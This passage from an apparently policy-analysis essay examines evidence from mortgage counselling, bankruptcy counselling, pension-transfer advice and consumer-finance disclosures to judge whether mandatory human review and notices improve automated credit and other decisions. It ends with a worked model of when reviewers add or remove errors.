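The pilot was unpopular with the people it was supposed to help. About 82 per cent of the area's residents were Black or Hispanic, and opponents accused the legislators of discrimination. Community groups protested, several lawsuits followed, and mortgage companies threatened to pull out. The state suspended the scheme in January 2007.

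### Separating the pilot from the market

American lending to people with poor credit was about to collapse, so a simple comparison of loans before and during the pilot would blame the counsellors for some of what the market was doing anyway. Agarwal and colleagues used a method called *difference-in-differences*. It measures the change in the pilot area and subtracts the change over the same months in a similar area without the rule:

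effect = (pilot area during − pilot area before) − (comparison area during − comparison area before)

A related paper, *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013), reports that applications to state-licensed lenders fell by 51 per cent in the pilot area and 14 per cent in the comparison area. The pilot's estimated effect is the difference, about 37 percentage points.

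The comparison depends on the assumption that both areas would otherwise have changed alike. The state had chosen the pilot area for its high foreclosure rate, so the economists compared it with twelve other Chicago zip codes that had similar incomes, poverty and unemployment. As a check, they built a second comparison group by matching each loan in the pilot area with the most similar loan made elsewhere in the city that month. They could also make a third and more revealing comparison, between borrowers within the pilot area, because the three score groups faced different rules.

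### Which borrowers changed their loans

Borrowers with low scores, who had to attend counselling whichever loan they chose, did not materially change the kind of loan they took. They took fewer of the listed products across all lenders, but largely because companies that specialised in those products had left. At lenders that stayed, Agarwal and colleagues found no statistical evidence that these borrowers had moved away from the loans counsellors warned about.

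The middle group could avoid counselling by choosing a different loan, and many did. At lenders that stayed, these borrowers became 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to take a loan that required them to get counselling. Borrowers with high scores could take the same loans without counselling, and they remained as likely to choose them. But they took fewer loans with early-repayment penalties or the other features that would have required them to see a counsellor.

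This pattern is hard to explain by information. If borrowers had learned something from the official list of risky loans, all three groups should have become warier of the loans on it. Instead, borrowing changed where the change let someone avoid a counselling session. However, the middle group did not cut back on loans with penalties or growing debt, which also triggered counselling. We also can't tell from the data whether borrowers avoided the session themselves or lenders steered them away from it. Most lenders that stayed continued to offer the risky products, so borrowers hadn't simply run out of choices.

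Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2020) reported the same main result in the journal version, *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling*, published six years later. They estimated that high-risk contracts fell by 10 to 40 per cent, entirely among people who were able to avoid counselling. The earlier version's fall of 6 to 7 percentage points was modest, given that products on the middle group's list had made up 88 per cent of pilot-area loans in the data before the scheme began.

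The easiest way to avoid counselling was to choose a safer loan, so people who avoided it did what the legislature wanted, though avoidance usually means a rule has failed.

### What happened after a warning

One counselling agency gave the economists its records of 191 sessions, which they matched with the mortgages borrowers eventually took out. Borrowers abandoned 36 of the offers, or about 19 per cent, and did so more often when the counsellor had called the loan unaffordable or fraudulent. The advice may have been useful, but some mortgage offers always fall through, and the sample contains no uncounselled borrowers for comparison.

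Of the 155 loans that went ahead, counsellors had raised no concerns about 101. About half of those still changed after the session, and a little over 40 per cent of the changed loans had lower monthly payments. Lenders and borrowers renegotiated the loans that counsellors had called unaffordable or fraudulent about as often, though those changes lowered the payments more often. Around half of all the problem loans that closed kept their original terms. Counsellors commonly recommended fixed rates, yet as many borrowers switched from a fixed rate to an adjustable one as the other way round.

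Federal mortgage records, which provide larger numbers, show that borrowers at lenders that stayed turned down approved loans no more often during the pilot than before it. During the pilot, counsellors told about half of the people they saw that the loan was, or might be, more than they could afford.

The pilot's design made the advice hard to follow. A borrower who turned down an offer and found another lender had to attend a second session. Many sessions took place only days before the closing date, when refusing the loan meant a long wait for money that the borrower might need for other debts. Borrowers with poor credit also had little bargaining power. Agarwal and colleagues suggest holding the session before anyone schedules a closing. The Chicago results are therefore weak evidence against counselling in general, but better evidence about warnings that arrive when a decision is nearly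 final, as they often do when someone reviews a finished recommendation.

Agarwal and colleagues (2013) could follow 121 of the agency's sessions through to loan performance. Loans that borrowers took despite a counsellor's flag were 6.5 percentage points more likely than the others to fall seriously behind within 18 months. For loans with signs of fraud, the gap was 12.3 points. The 6.5-point gap could be due to chance in such a small sample. If it is real, the counsellors could recognise a bad loan but had no power to stop it. Sterz and colleagues put that power first among their conditions for effective oversight. A loan officer who can override a score doesn't have to persuade anybody, but may not interview the borrower or see proof of income, as the Chicago counsellors did.

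### Why defaults fell

Lenders reacted more strongly than borrowers did. Of the 89 state-licensed lenders active in the area before the pilot, 46 kept lending there during it. State-licensed lenders made 61 per cent fewer loans, and the exempt banks did not make up the difference. Some of the lenders that left came back as soon as the state dropped the rule.

Borrowers defaulted less often on the loans that were still made. Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2009) report in *Do Financial Counseling Mandates Improve Mortgage Choice and Performance?* that low-score borrowers who had to attend counselling were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to default within 18 months than similar borrowers elsewhere. The usual default rate for such borrowers had been 17 per cent. The improvement remained when the economists looked only at lenders that had stayed.

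Since counselled borrowers had barely changed their loans, Agarwal and colleagues gave most of the credit to lenders, who knew that an outsider would look at each offer. They point out that rejection rates at the remaining lenders rose by 3.4 to 3.9 percentage points more than in the comparison area. Loans without full proof of income also became less common, even among low-score borrowers, who had to attend counselling whichever loan they chose. The deterrent was fairly direct, because a lender had little reason to skip the paperwork when the borrower would soon show it to a counsellor.

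The same economists later reached a different conclusion in a 2013 analysis that used exempt lenders as a further comparison. They found that defaults among low-score customers of state-licensed lenders fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, from a base of 27 per cent. The result was statistically reliable only against the loan-by-loan comparison group. It disappeared at lenders that had stayed, so Agarwal and colleagues attributed all the improvement to the departure of the others. When they pooled borrowers with all scores, they also found no decline in loans without full proof of income.

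Part of the disagreement may come from how the two papers define a lender that stayed. The earlier one required an average of at least one loan a week and found nine state-licensed subprime lenders that qualified. The later one counted any lender that made loans every month and kept at least a tenth of its usual volume.

*Steering clear of risky mortgages* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published 2020 article, reports that counselled borrowers defaulted less for about a year and a half, after which the effect practically vanished. Defaults fell more among borrowers who had avoided counselling by choosing safer loans. If the counselled borrowers were only defaulting later, the 4.5 points from 2009 overstate how much the pilot protected them. But the 2013 analysis still found an improvement after 36 months, though it covered low-score borrowers at state-licensed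 lenders generally.

It seems safe to conclude that the prospect of outside review changed what lenders did. It is much less certain that the lenders who stayed prevented many defaults by lending more carefully, and anyone quoting the 2009 figure should also cite the later papers.

A fall in defaults also doesn't show that borrowers were better off. In a footnote to the 2009 paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that lowering the risk of default by five percentage points is worth about $2,850 per borrower, against a fee of $300, because a typical house in the area cost $190,000 and a foreclosure destroys perhaps 30 per cent of a home's value. They decline to rely on this estimate because it ignores the people who could no longer get a mortgage. Some of those people escaped a ruinous loan, but an unknown number of others would have repaid.

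### Counselling before bankruptcy

Since October 2005, almost everyone filing for personal bankruptcy in the United States has had to get a briefing from an approved non-profit credit counselling agency in the 180 days beforehand. The agency outlines the alternatives and helps with a budget. Congress wanted people to make an informed choice, because bankruptcy can ruin a credit record for years.

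The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the rule about eighteen months after it took effect. In *Bankruptcy Reform* (2007), the auditors found the sessions competently run. They usually cost $50 or less, the agencies generally covered what the law required, and few clients complained. About 88 per cent of sessions took place by telephone or online. One provider said the conversation with a counsellor in internet sessions typically lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

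GAO's auditors could not tell whether the counselling sessions did any good. By the time most people saw a counsellor, they had already consulted a bankruptcy lawyer and faced serious problems such as imminent foreclosure. Lawyers, consumer advocates and several agencies told GAO that most clients no longer had a realistic alternative to bankruptcy. Agencies and lawyers' representatives estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of clients went on to a debt management plan to repay creditors through the agency, and an industry survey put the figure at about 3 per cent. Critics had feared that agencies would push people into these plans for profit, so the low figures are partly good news, but they also suggest that counselling rarely changed what clients did.

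This argument relied largely on anecdotes because nobody tracked how many of the people counselled went on to file for bankruptcy. During roughly the first half of 2006, agencies issued 381,005 certificates and people filed 263,408 bankruptcy petitions. Married couples filing together needed two certificates, agencies reissued certificates to correct misspelled names, and people could file months after the session, so the gap doesn't mean that almost a third of the people counselled changed their minds. Each certificate had a unique number, but the courts did not record it, and the Justice Department's Trustee Program, which ran the scheme, did not collect clients' names, so no one could link a session to a filing.

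GAO recommended a way of tracking outcomes, and the Trustee Program agreed. In September 2007 it hired a research company, Abt Associates, which designed a study to follow clients for 18 months. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented because a method for assessing outcomes now existed. That is a low standard, since designing a study doesn't establish whether counselling works.

Twelve years after the audit, a commission of bankruptcy specialists was still relying mostly on experience. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Final Report of the ABI Commission on Consumer Bankruptcy* (2019) recommended abolishing the requirement because "the almost universal experience of professionals in the bankruptcy system" was that its costs outweighed its benefits. The commissioners also cited interviews with debtors by the law professor Michael Sousa, who thought people reached the counsellor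 too late to use the alternatives. Seven years earlier, however, the institute's *Record Number of Respondents to Latest ABI Quick Poll* (2012) had reported that 79 per cent of more than 800 votes were against Congress repealing the rule. People choose whether to answer such polls, so the result is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thought.

The requirement was meant to widen debtors' choices, but it did real damage to a few of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Counseling Requirements for Consumer Bankruptcy* (2010) describes a debtor named Dixon, who filed for bankruptcy on the day his house was due to be sold in foreclosure. Filing normally halts such a sale. Dixon said that after learning about the requirement, he had been told to expect a two-week wait for telephone counselling, or 24 hours for the internet version. He asked the court to let him take the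 counselling later. The court refused and rejected his petition, and an appeal panel upheld the decision because state law had given him 20 days' notice of the sale.

### When the adviser profits from the answer

The counsellors in Chicago had no obvious interest in whether a loan went ahead. Many of the advisers in the British pension scandal did.

A defined-benefit pension pays an income for life, usually based on salary and years of service. A member can often exchange it for a lump sum in a personal pension, which may run out. Most people would be worse off if they did this, so since 2015 British law has required anyone whose pension is worth more than £30,000 to take advice from a regulated adviser before transferring. As in Chicago, the member does not have to follow the advice.

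When British Steel's pension scheme was restructured in 2017, members had to decide what to do with their pensions. Almost 8,000 transferred out after taking advice, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel pension scheme* (2022). They were around 18 per cent of those eligible, according to Professional Adviser's *Final rules dates British Steel redress confirmed*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the advisers, later examined a sample of files. It judged 47 per cent of the British Steel advice unsuitable and 21 per cent suitable. The remaining 32 per cent of files had gaps in the information, according to Pensions Age's *47% of British Steel advice deemed unsuitable*. Just under a fifth of the advice the FCA sampled from other pension schemes was unsuitable.

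The gap between the two groups matters because the legal requirement was the same for both. Aggressive firms had targeted steelworkers. Financial Planning Today's *Only 21% of BSPS transfer advice suitable* reports that many of the workers paid contingent fees, which the adviser earned only if the transfer went ahead. This gives an adviser a strong reason to approve the transfer, even one who knows the subject, has all the papers and is free to refuse. The FCA has since banned most contingent charging, with an exception for people on low incomes who could not otherwise afford advice.

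No one knows how many transfers the requirement prevented. MoneyAge's *FCA ‘disappointed’ with findings from pension transfer advice review* reports that a separate FCA review of 18 firms found that almost 30,000 of the 48,248 clients they had advised had transferred. The other 18,000 or so took advice and kept their pensions. Some of them may have listened to an honest adviser, but others may never have seriously intended to transfer. The FCA judged 49 per cent of the advice suitable, but it had targeted these firms, so the figure does not represent the whole market.

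Compulsory advice may have made things worse for some steelworkers. Anyone who wanted to transfer had to find an adviser, which brought customers to the firms that wanted their fees. A professional's recommendation may also have reassured members who would otherwise have hesitated. Green warns about this false security, and it cost some people part of their retirement income.

The advisers' files at least gave the regulator something to inspect, and it eventually set up a compensation scheme. But its rules came more than five years after the transfers, and some people who received unsuitable advice may get nothing. Corporate Adviser's *Almost half of British Steel pension advice unsuitable* explains that a guaranteed income has become cheaper to buy, so some members' savings may now be enough to replace the pension they gave up.

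In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who handles complaints against the FCA, reported on the cases of 189 former members. The Commissioner found, as several earlier inquiries had, that the FCA had not acted firmly or quickly enough for the scale of the bad advice. The FCA rejects that conclusion but points to improvements since then, including closer work with other pension bodies. Either way, the FCA still had to check what the professionals were doing, even though every member was required to see one.

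### Four channels, and what they predict for reviews

Besides deterrence and avoidance, a mandatory step can change outcomes in two other ways. It can give somebody *information* that changes the decision, and it can make people lose *access* to what they wanted because of delay, expense or a supplier's departure. The strength of the evidence for these effects varies greatly across the three mandates.

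| Channel | Chicago mortgages | US bankruptcy | British pension transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Weak: few counselled borrowers changed course | Weak: most people came too late | Unclear: some clients stayed, but much advice was bad |
| Deterrence | Good evidence of stricter lending; effect on defaults disputed | No evidence | Little sign of it among the firms that advised steelworkers |
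| Avoidance | Strong: borrowers switched to loans without a session | Little room for it | No evidence |
| Lost access | Strong: lenders left and lending fell sharply | Real in some cases, such as Dixon's | Possible: about 700 firms stopped advising on transfers |

The information channel should work better in a review of an automated decision than it did in these cases, because a loan officer can act on what she learns, while a borrower with poor credit often could not. This depends on whether she notices the mistake, whether she gets the file before the bank has committed itself, and what her incentives are. An officer whose bonus falls with every override has much the same incentive problem as an adviser on a contingent fee. Disclosure mandates are a harder test of the information channel, since they leave people to read the facts on their own.

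The most important feature of the Chicago pilot for deterrence was that the counsellors came from outside and reported to the state. Reviewers under the European and American laws work for the deployer or at its direction. A bank's credit team has less to fear from a colleague than from someone who reports to a regulator, so the Chicago evidence probably overstates how much an internal review will deter. Internal reviews should deter more where outsiders may later see the record. California sometimes requires an employer to prove it carried out a review, which could strengthen deterrence if employees or public prosecutors bring enough cases.

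Whether avoiding a rule does any good depends on the easiest way to avoid it. In Chicago, that was usually a safer loan. Deployers can avoid the Californian and European rules by giving the system's output a smaller official role, which need not improve the decision. Employers in New York City seem to have found a similar way around a law on hiring software. A legislature could try to reproduce Chicago's unintended benefit by exempting deployers that do something useful instead, such as correcting their data at the source.

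Lost access would probably hurt some people much more than others. A worker facing dismissal keeps her wages during a review held before the decision, so delay helps her. A family waiting for a first benefit payment is closer to Dixon's position, and a slow review could leave it unable to pay the rent. If reviews are expensive, lenders might also stop offering small loans. The people who would have taken those loans would not be counted among wrongly refused applicants, because no lender would have refused them.

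These predictions differ enough to test. If reviews work by providing information, decisions should improve in the files that reviewers open. If reviews work by deterrence, decisions should also improve in files that no reviewer opens. If people avoid reviews, cases should cluster just outside the legal trigger, as when Chicago borrowers chose loans that didn't trigger counselling. To detect lost access, a regulator would have to count applications, withdrawals and discontinued products as well as refusals, starting before the rule takes effect.

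## What compulsory disclosure has changed

Legislators require disclosure far more often than counselling, because a printed notice needs no counsellors and bills that demand one rarely meet opposition. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure rules. They concluded that failure is inherent in mandated disclosure. If they are right, review on request may fail before a review begins, because people usually learn from a notice that they can ask for one.

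### Why notices might fail, and how to tell

Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to disclosure mandates that give people a standard set of facts to help them choose. They argue that these mandates depend on an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". The legislature has to pick the right facts, the business has to present them fairly, and the recipient has to notice the document, read it, understand it and act on it. If 70% of those who reach each of the recipient's four steps complete it, only about 24% of recipients complete all four.

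Clearer wording might make a single document useful, but people receive a great many. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of his book with Schneider, gives the example of a mortgage form simplified by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. The form did well in trials, but at a real closing the borrower receives it as one of at least 50. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think useless notices do harm, because a legislature that has required one can avoid writing a harder rule that might work. Green makes a similar complaint about human oversight.

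Richard Craswell, another law professor, agrees with roughly 85 per cent of this. But in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success or Failure* (2013), he calls the claim that disclosure almost never works far too broad, because it ignores one purpose of disclosure. *Static* disclosures are meant to help people choose better among the products already on sale, while *dynamic* disclosures are meant to make sellers improve their products. A dynamic disclosure might succeed even if most customers ignore it, so a survey showing that few people read a label doesn't settle whether the label works. Finding out requires checking whether the product improved and whether it would have improved anyway.

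In an essay for The Regulatory Review, the economist Ginger Jin gives examples of improvements that followed disclosure. After Medicare, the American health programme for older people, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the poorly rated centres, although their patient numbers did not change. Large water utilities cut their violations by 30 to 44 per cent once they had to report contaminants to customers, who could hardly switch to another supplier. Ben-Shahar and Schneider replied in *Response to Disclosurites* that a few modest successes do not make up for so many large failures. That is a fair argument against requiring more disclosure everywhere, but it is less helpful for deciding whether one particular notice is worth requiring.

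### Credit cards: a warning and a limit on fees

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 required disclosures and directly limited what banks could charge. From February 2010, monthly statements had to show how long it would take, and what it would cost, to repay the balance by minimum payments alone, as well as the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months. The act also restricted late fees and stopped banks charging customers for going over their credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance.

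Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured both parts in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015) by following 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. Agarwal and Chomsisengphet had also worked on the Chicago mortgage study. The act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which banks issue and market in much the same way, so they could again use difference-in-differences, with the business cards as the comparison group.

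Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the fee limits saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year. People with credit scores below 660 saved about $58 per account per year, and everyone else less than $8. The banks' main lobby group argued that the act had raised interest rates and reduced lending. The researchers found no sign of either, although they couldn't rule out that banks recovered up to 61 per cent of the lost fees through higher interest.

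The repayment disclosure did much less. The share of cardholders paying at the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 per cent. That saved at most $57 million a year in interest, about a two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved. Many people who banked online would have had to open a copy of their full statement to see the warning. Printing a few extra lines is cheap, so the disclosure may still have been worth requiring, but a law that required only the disclosure would have achieved very little.

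Among customers with low credit scores, the largest saving came from the rule on over-limit fees. The rule still allowed the fees, but customers who ignored the bank's letters, and could be charged before the act, no longer paid them. Prior review has the same advantage over review on request, because it covers people who do nothing.

An experiment in Mexico suggests that better design would not have improved the repayment warning. The economists Enrique Seira, Alan Elizondo and Eduardo Laguna-Müggenburg persuaded a large bank to send indebted cardholders randomly assigned messages based on the best available research, including their own interest rate, the time they would need to repay, and a comparison with similar customers. Ben-Shahar reviewed the results for Jotwell in 2017 and reported that the effects were tiny or nil, and that any change faded within two months. The repayment-time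 message increased defaults. Ben-Shahar was not a neutral reviewer, since the results supported his book, but a randomised trial with more than 160,000 participants is hard to dismiss.

### Payday loans: a sheet of paper before signing

A disclosure rule for payday lenders in Texas did better. These lenders offer a few hundred dollars until the borrower's next payday, and many borrowers renew the loan repeatedly, paying a new fee each time. Since January 2012, lenders in Texas have had to give customers a sheet before every loan. It shows the dollar cost of renewing for up to three months, how the interest rate compares with those of other kinds of credit, and the share of typical borrowers who renew five times or more (four in ten).

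Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, used loan records from several states and found that the disclosure sheet reduced lending by 13 per cent. The reduction lasted for at least the six months they studied, and lenders did not raise their prices to compensate. Every demographic group that Wang and Burke examined borrowed less, whereas Ben-Shahar and Schneider suspect that food labels mainly help educated readers.

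Austin and Dallas went further and, from the same day, capped payday loans at 20 per cent of the borrower's gross monthly income and required each renewal to pay off a quarter of the original sum. Lenders ignored the rules until the cities began enforcing them, on 1 May in Austin and 17 June in Dallas. Lending then fell by 61 per cent in Austin and 44 per cent in Dallas. Colorado's new act could meet the same problem, because the legislature has budgeted very little for enforcing it.

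Economists disagree about whether payday loans do more harm than good, so less borrowing does not prove that the borrowers were better off. Still, the sheet clearly changed what some people did, but the card warning had little effect. One likely reason is timing. A payday customer reads the sheet before signing and can walk away, whereas a cardholder who reads the warning already owes the money and may be unable to pay more. Another possible reason is that a payday loan is a simple product with few features, as Wang and Burke point out. Their study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

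### Restaurant grades: a card in the window

The best-known evidence that disclosure changes how sellers behave comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced cards showing each restaurant's hygiene grade in 1998. Most of the county's cities soon made restaurants display them. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the period they studied, and credited the cards with an increase of about 5 per cent. They also found that a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before the cards, but that afterwards an A brought in about 5 per cent more than a B.

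Scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient, which is quite likely when a poor grade can drive away a restaurant's customers. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that they had fallen by 20 per cent, which lenient marking could not explain. Supporters of restaurant grades cited that figure in many later debates, and nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted grading.

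Later research has weakened the evidence for this figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced it with data from the original years, then extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer series showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced. As the outbreak faded, admissions fell across the region, and the original method produced almost the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to the rest of California, but accept that the fall is not statistically significant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring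 counties too.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenues, so there is still good reason to think customers noticed the cards and restaurants had a motive to clean up. But independent evidence that restaurants did clean up is missing. Anyone who judges human reviews by their paperwork faces the same problem. If a regulator rewards banks for completing many reviews, the number will probably go up whether or not the decisions improve.

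A later project in San Francisco tested the effect of displaying hygiene scores more prominently. According to the conference abstract *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting the scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent. An alert for the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9 per cent, and a restaurant that had received an alert was less likely to get a second.

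A refusal letter lacks most of what made these grades effective. It goes to one person, who can't see how the bank treated anybody else. Other customers don't see it before choosing a bank, so a bank that sends vague letters loses little business. Customers would be more likely to put pressure on banks if a regulator published, for each bank, how many refusals people challenged and how many the bank reversed.

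### Notices after a credit refusal

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must send an *adverse-action notice* that gives the specific reasons or explains how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

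This is quite different from the standard fact sheet that Ben-Shahar and Schneider have in mind, because the information is about the recipient, who has just been refused a loan and presumably wants to know why. If the nurse with the repaid debt lived in Ohio, her notice might list overdue debts among the reasons. She knows she has none, so she would have a good idea what to look for in her credit report. But neither law requires the bank to reopen her application once the agency has corrected the file, so she would have to apply again.

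Complex models make it harder to give accurate reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when an algorithm makes those reasons difficult to identify. The CFPB (2023) added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that reason is not the true one. The bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and the law firm WBK reports in *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the bureau withdrew several documents on the subject. The duty to give specific reasons survives because it comes from the act and its regulation, but lenders have less official guidance on how to meet it when they use a complex model.

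### Colorado's two notices

From January 2027, deployers in Colorado will have to give notice twice. The first notice must tell people, before a consequential decision, that a system will be used in it. The act, as passed by the Colorado General Assembly, lets deployers comply with a prominent public notice or a link close to the point where the person applies. Someone applying to a bank can do little with this notice, because the act does not entitle her to have a person decide instead and another bank may well use a similar system. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticisms apply to this notice almost unchanged.

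The second notice, due within thirty days of an adverse outcome, is far more useful because it tells people how to ask for a human review. Oddly, the statute does not expressly require it to give the reasons for the decision. The attorney general's department tried to fill the gap in August with draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under that draft:

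- The notice must give the principal reasons, and "internal standards or policies" does not count as one.
- If a score was among the main reasons, the notice must disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. In the draft's example, a tenant who has to pay a higher deposit learns that her risk score for property damage was 82 out of 100.
- If the person asks, the deployer must name every source of the data, including the original source behind any data broker.
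- If missing information caused the refusal, the notice must say what is missing. The deployer need not accept it, however, until the person requests a human review.

Colorado lets a lender that already sends a federal adverse-action notice add the state's information about the system and the person's rights, without writing a second explanation. A nurse in Denver would be better off than one in Ohio, because the same letter would give a reason to suspect a mistake and a way to have the bank review the decision again.

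These details may change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that several provisions still go beyond the statute. It also wants at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. After what happened in Austin and Dallas, that promise about enforcement could matter more than the wording of any notice.

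The August draft might also change deployers' behaviour even if applicants never read the letters they receive. Under the draft, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot explain the principal reasons for an adverse result. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, tells employers that they will not be able to use a hiring tool for decisions in the state if its vendor can't supply those reasons. That would be a dynamic effect in Craswell's sense, but it would depend on whether the stated reasons are the true ones, which an outsider may find difficult to check.

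### From 10,000 refusals to 27 corrections

The table uses invented figures to show how people drop out between a refusal and a corrected decision. In this example, a lender refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them (5 per cent) by mistake.

| Step | Assumed share who get past it | Wrongly refused people left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a mistaken refusal | – | 500 |
| Open and read the notice | 60% | 300 |
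| Realise that something in it is wrong | 50% | 150 |
| Ask for a review | 40% | 60 |
| Send the evidence the reviewer needs | 75% | 45 |
| Get the decision corrected | 60% | 27 |

None of these rates is especially pessimistic, yet the lender corrects only about one mistake in twenty. A perfect reviewer would raise the number corrected from 27 to 45. If the lender instead cleaned up its data enough to prevent a tenth of the mistakes, 50 people would benefit without having to do anything. The people who drop out are also unlikely to be a random selection, because most of these steps are harder for someone who reads English with difficulty or works two jobs.

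Review on request has one statistical advantage over reviewing every refusal. If 2 per cent of the 9,500 people whom the lender rightly refused also request a review, they add 190 requests to the 60 from people with a good case. Real mistakes then make up 24 per cent of the requests, compared with 5 per cent of all refusals. Reviewers can wrongly overturn up to about 14 per cent of the correct refusals they see before they add more errors than they remove. The limit was about 3 per cent when the nurse's bank reviewed every refusal, with the same share of mistakes.

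But this only works if people with a good case are much more likely to ask than others. If everyone asked at the same rate, 12 per cent, the limit would fall to about 2.4 per cent. A vague notice makes equal rates more likely, because people cannot tell from it whether they have a case. A specific notice prompts more people with a good case to ask and gives the others less reason to. If it raised the share who realise that something is wrong from 50 to 80 per cent, the lender would correct 43 decisions instead of 27.

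### When a notice helps

Even a specific notice can arrive too late. Colorado's thirty-day deadline runs from the decision. That may be soon enough for someone who can still take out the loan next month, but by then an employer may have hired somebody else or a landlord may have let the flat. In such cases, a legislature would need to require the notice before the opportunity disappears, or make the deployer hold the job or flat open during a review. Of the three lending disclosures, only the payday sheet changed borrowing much, and it reached people before they signed.

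The notice also has to lead to someone who can change the result. If an American borrower proves her case to the credit reporting agency, the agency can correct her file but can't grant her loan. A Colorado borrower can take the same proof to a reviewer with authority to reverse the refusal, if the bank accepts that a review is "commercially reasonable". The steps in the table multiply, so if that reviewer agrees with the score every time, the lender corrects none of the 500 mistakes, however good its letters are.

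## Whether reviewers can tell a wrong output from a right one

A review corrects a mistake only if the reviewer notices it, and most research on automation bias measures how often people notice them. A review's overall effect on errors also depends on how often reviewers reverse correct outputs.

### How good a reviewer has to be

The inequality for the nurse's bank holds for system outputs of any kind, with *e* as the share of outputs that are wrong, and *c* and *f* as the shares of wrong and correct outputs that reviewers reverse. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

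*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The left-hand term counts the mistakes that reviewers miss, and the right-hand term counts those they add. As a ratio, the condition for review to reduce errors is

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

For reviews to correct more errors than they introduce, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a correct one if 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and more than four times as likely if 20 per cent are wrong. The table applies the formula to 10,000 invented cases, assuming reviewers catch 40 per cent of the mistakes.

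| Outputs wrong (*e*) | Correct outputs reversed (*f*) | Errors before review | Mistakes missed | Mistakes added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 240 | 1,440 |
| 5% | 3% | 500 | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| 5% | 1% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 159 |

Reviewers who wrongly reverse only 1 per cent of correct outputs improve a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time but damage one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, even though they are equally skilled with both. In 10,000 cases, the more accurate system makes only 100 mistakes for them to find, and they wrongly reverse 99 of its 9,900 correct outputs. Even perfect reviewers would have to read all 10,000 files to remove those 100 mistakes.

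Reviewers may also become less attentive as the system improves. The business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to oversee a system becomes harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable (Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, *When better AI makes oversight harder*). If so, *c* falls along with *e*, and reviews find fewer errors while costing the bank more.

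A reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones reverses both equally often, which adds errors whenever the system is right more than half the time. A reviewer who approves every output leaves the error rate unchanged, and so is better for accuracy in those cases.

If the bank reviews only refusals, *e* becomes the share of refusals that are wrong, which can differ a lot from the overall error rate. Suppose 10,000 applications produce 3,000 refusals and 500 mistakes, 400 of which are wrong refusals. About 13 per cent of refusals are wrong, so the required ratio drops from 19 to 6.5. Reviewers who catch 40 per cent of mistakes and reverse 3 per cent of correct outputs would correct 160 wrong refusals and overturn 78 correct ones, reducing total errors to 418. If they also reviewed approvals, total errors would rise to 585. But if only 100 of the 500 mistakes were wrong refusals, reviewing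 refusals alone would correct 40 and overturn 87 correct ones, raising total errors to 547.

The required ratio changes again if one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a wrong refusal does *k* times as much harm as a wrong approval, reviewing refusals is worthwhile when *k* × *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*. Many people would put *k* well above one for a family whose benefit stops by mistake. A lender counting only its own money might put it below one, because a bad loan can cost it the whole sum, while refusing a good customer costs it only the profit. The bank and the nurse could therefore agree on *e*, *c* and *f* but still disagree about whether the review is worthwhile.

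### Reviewers who see only what the system saw

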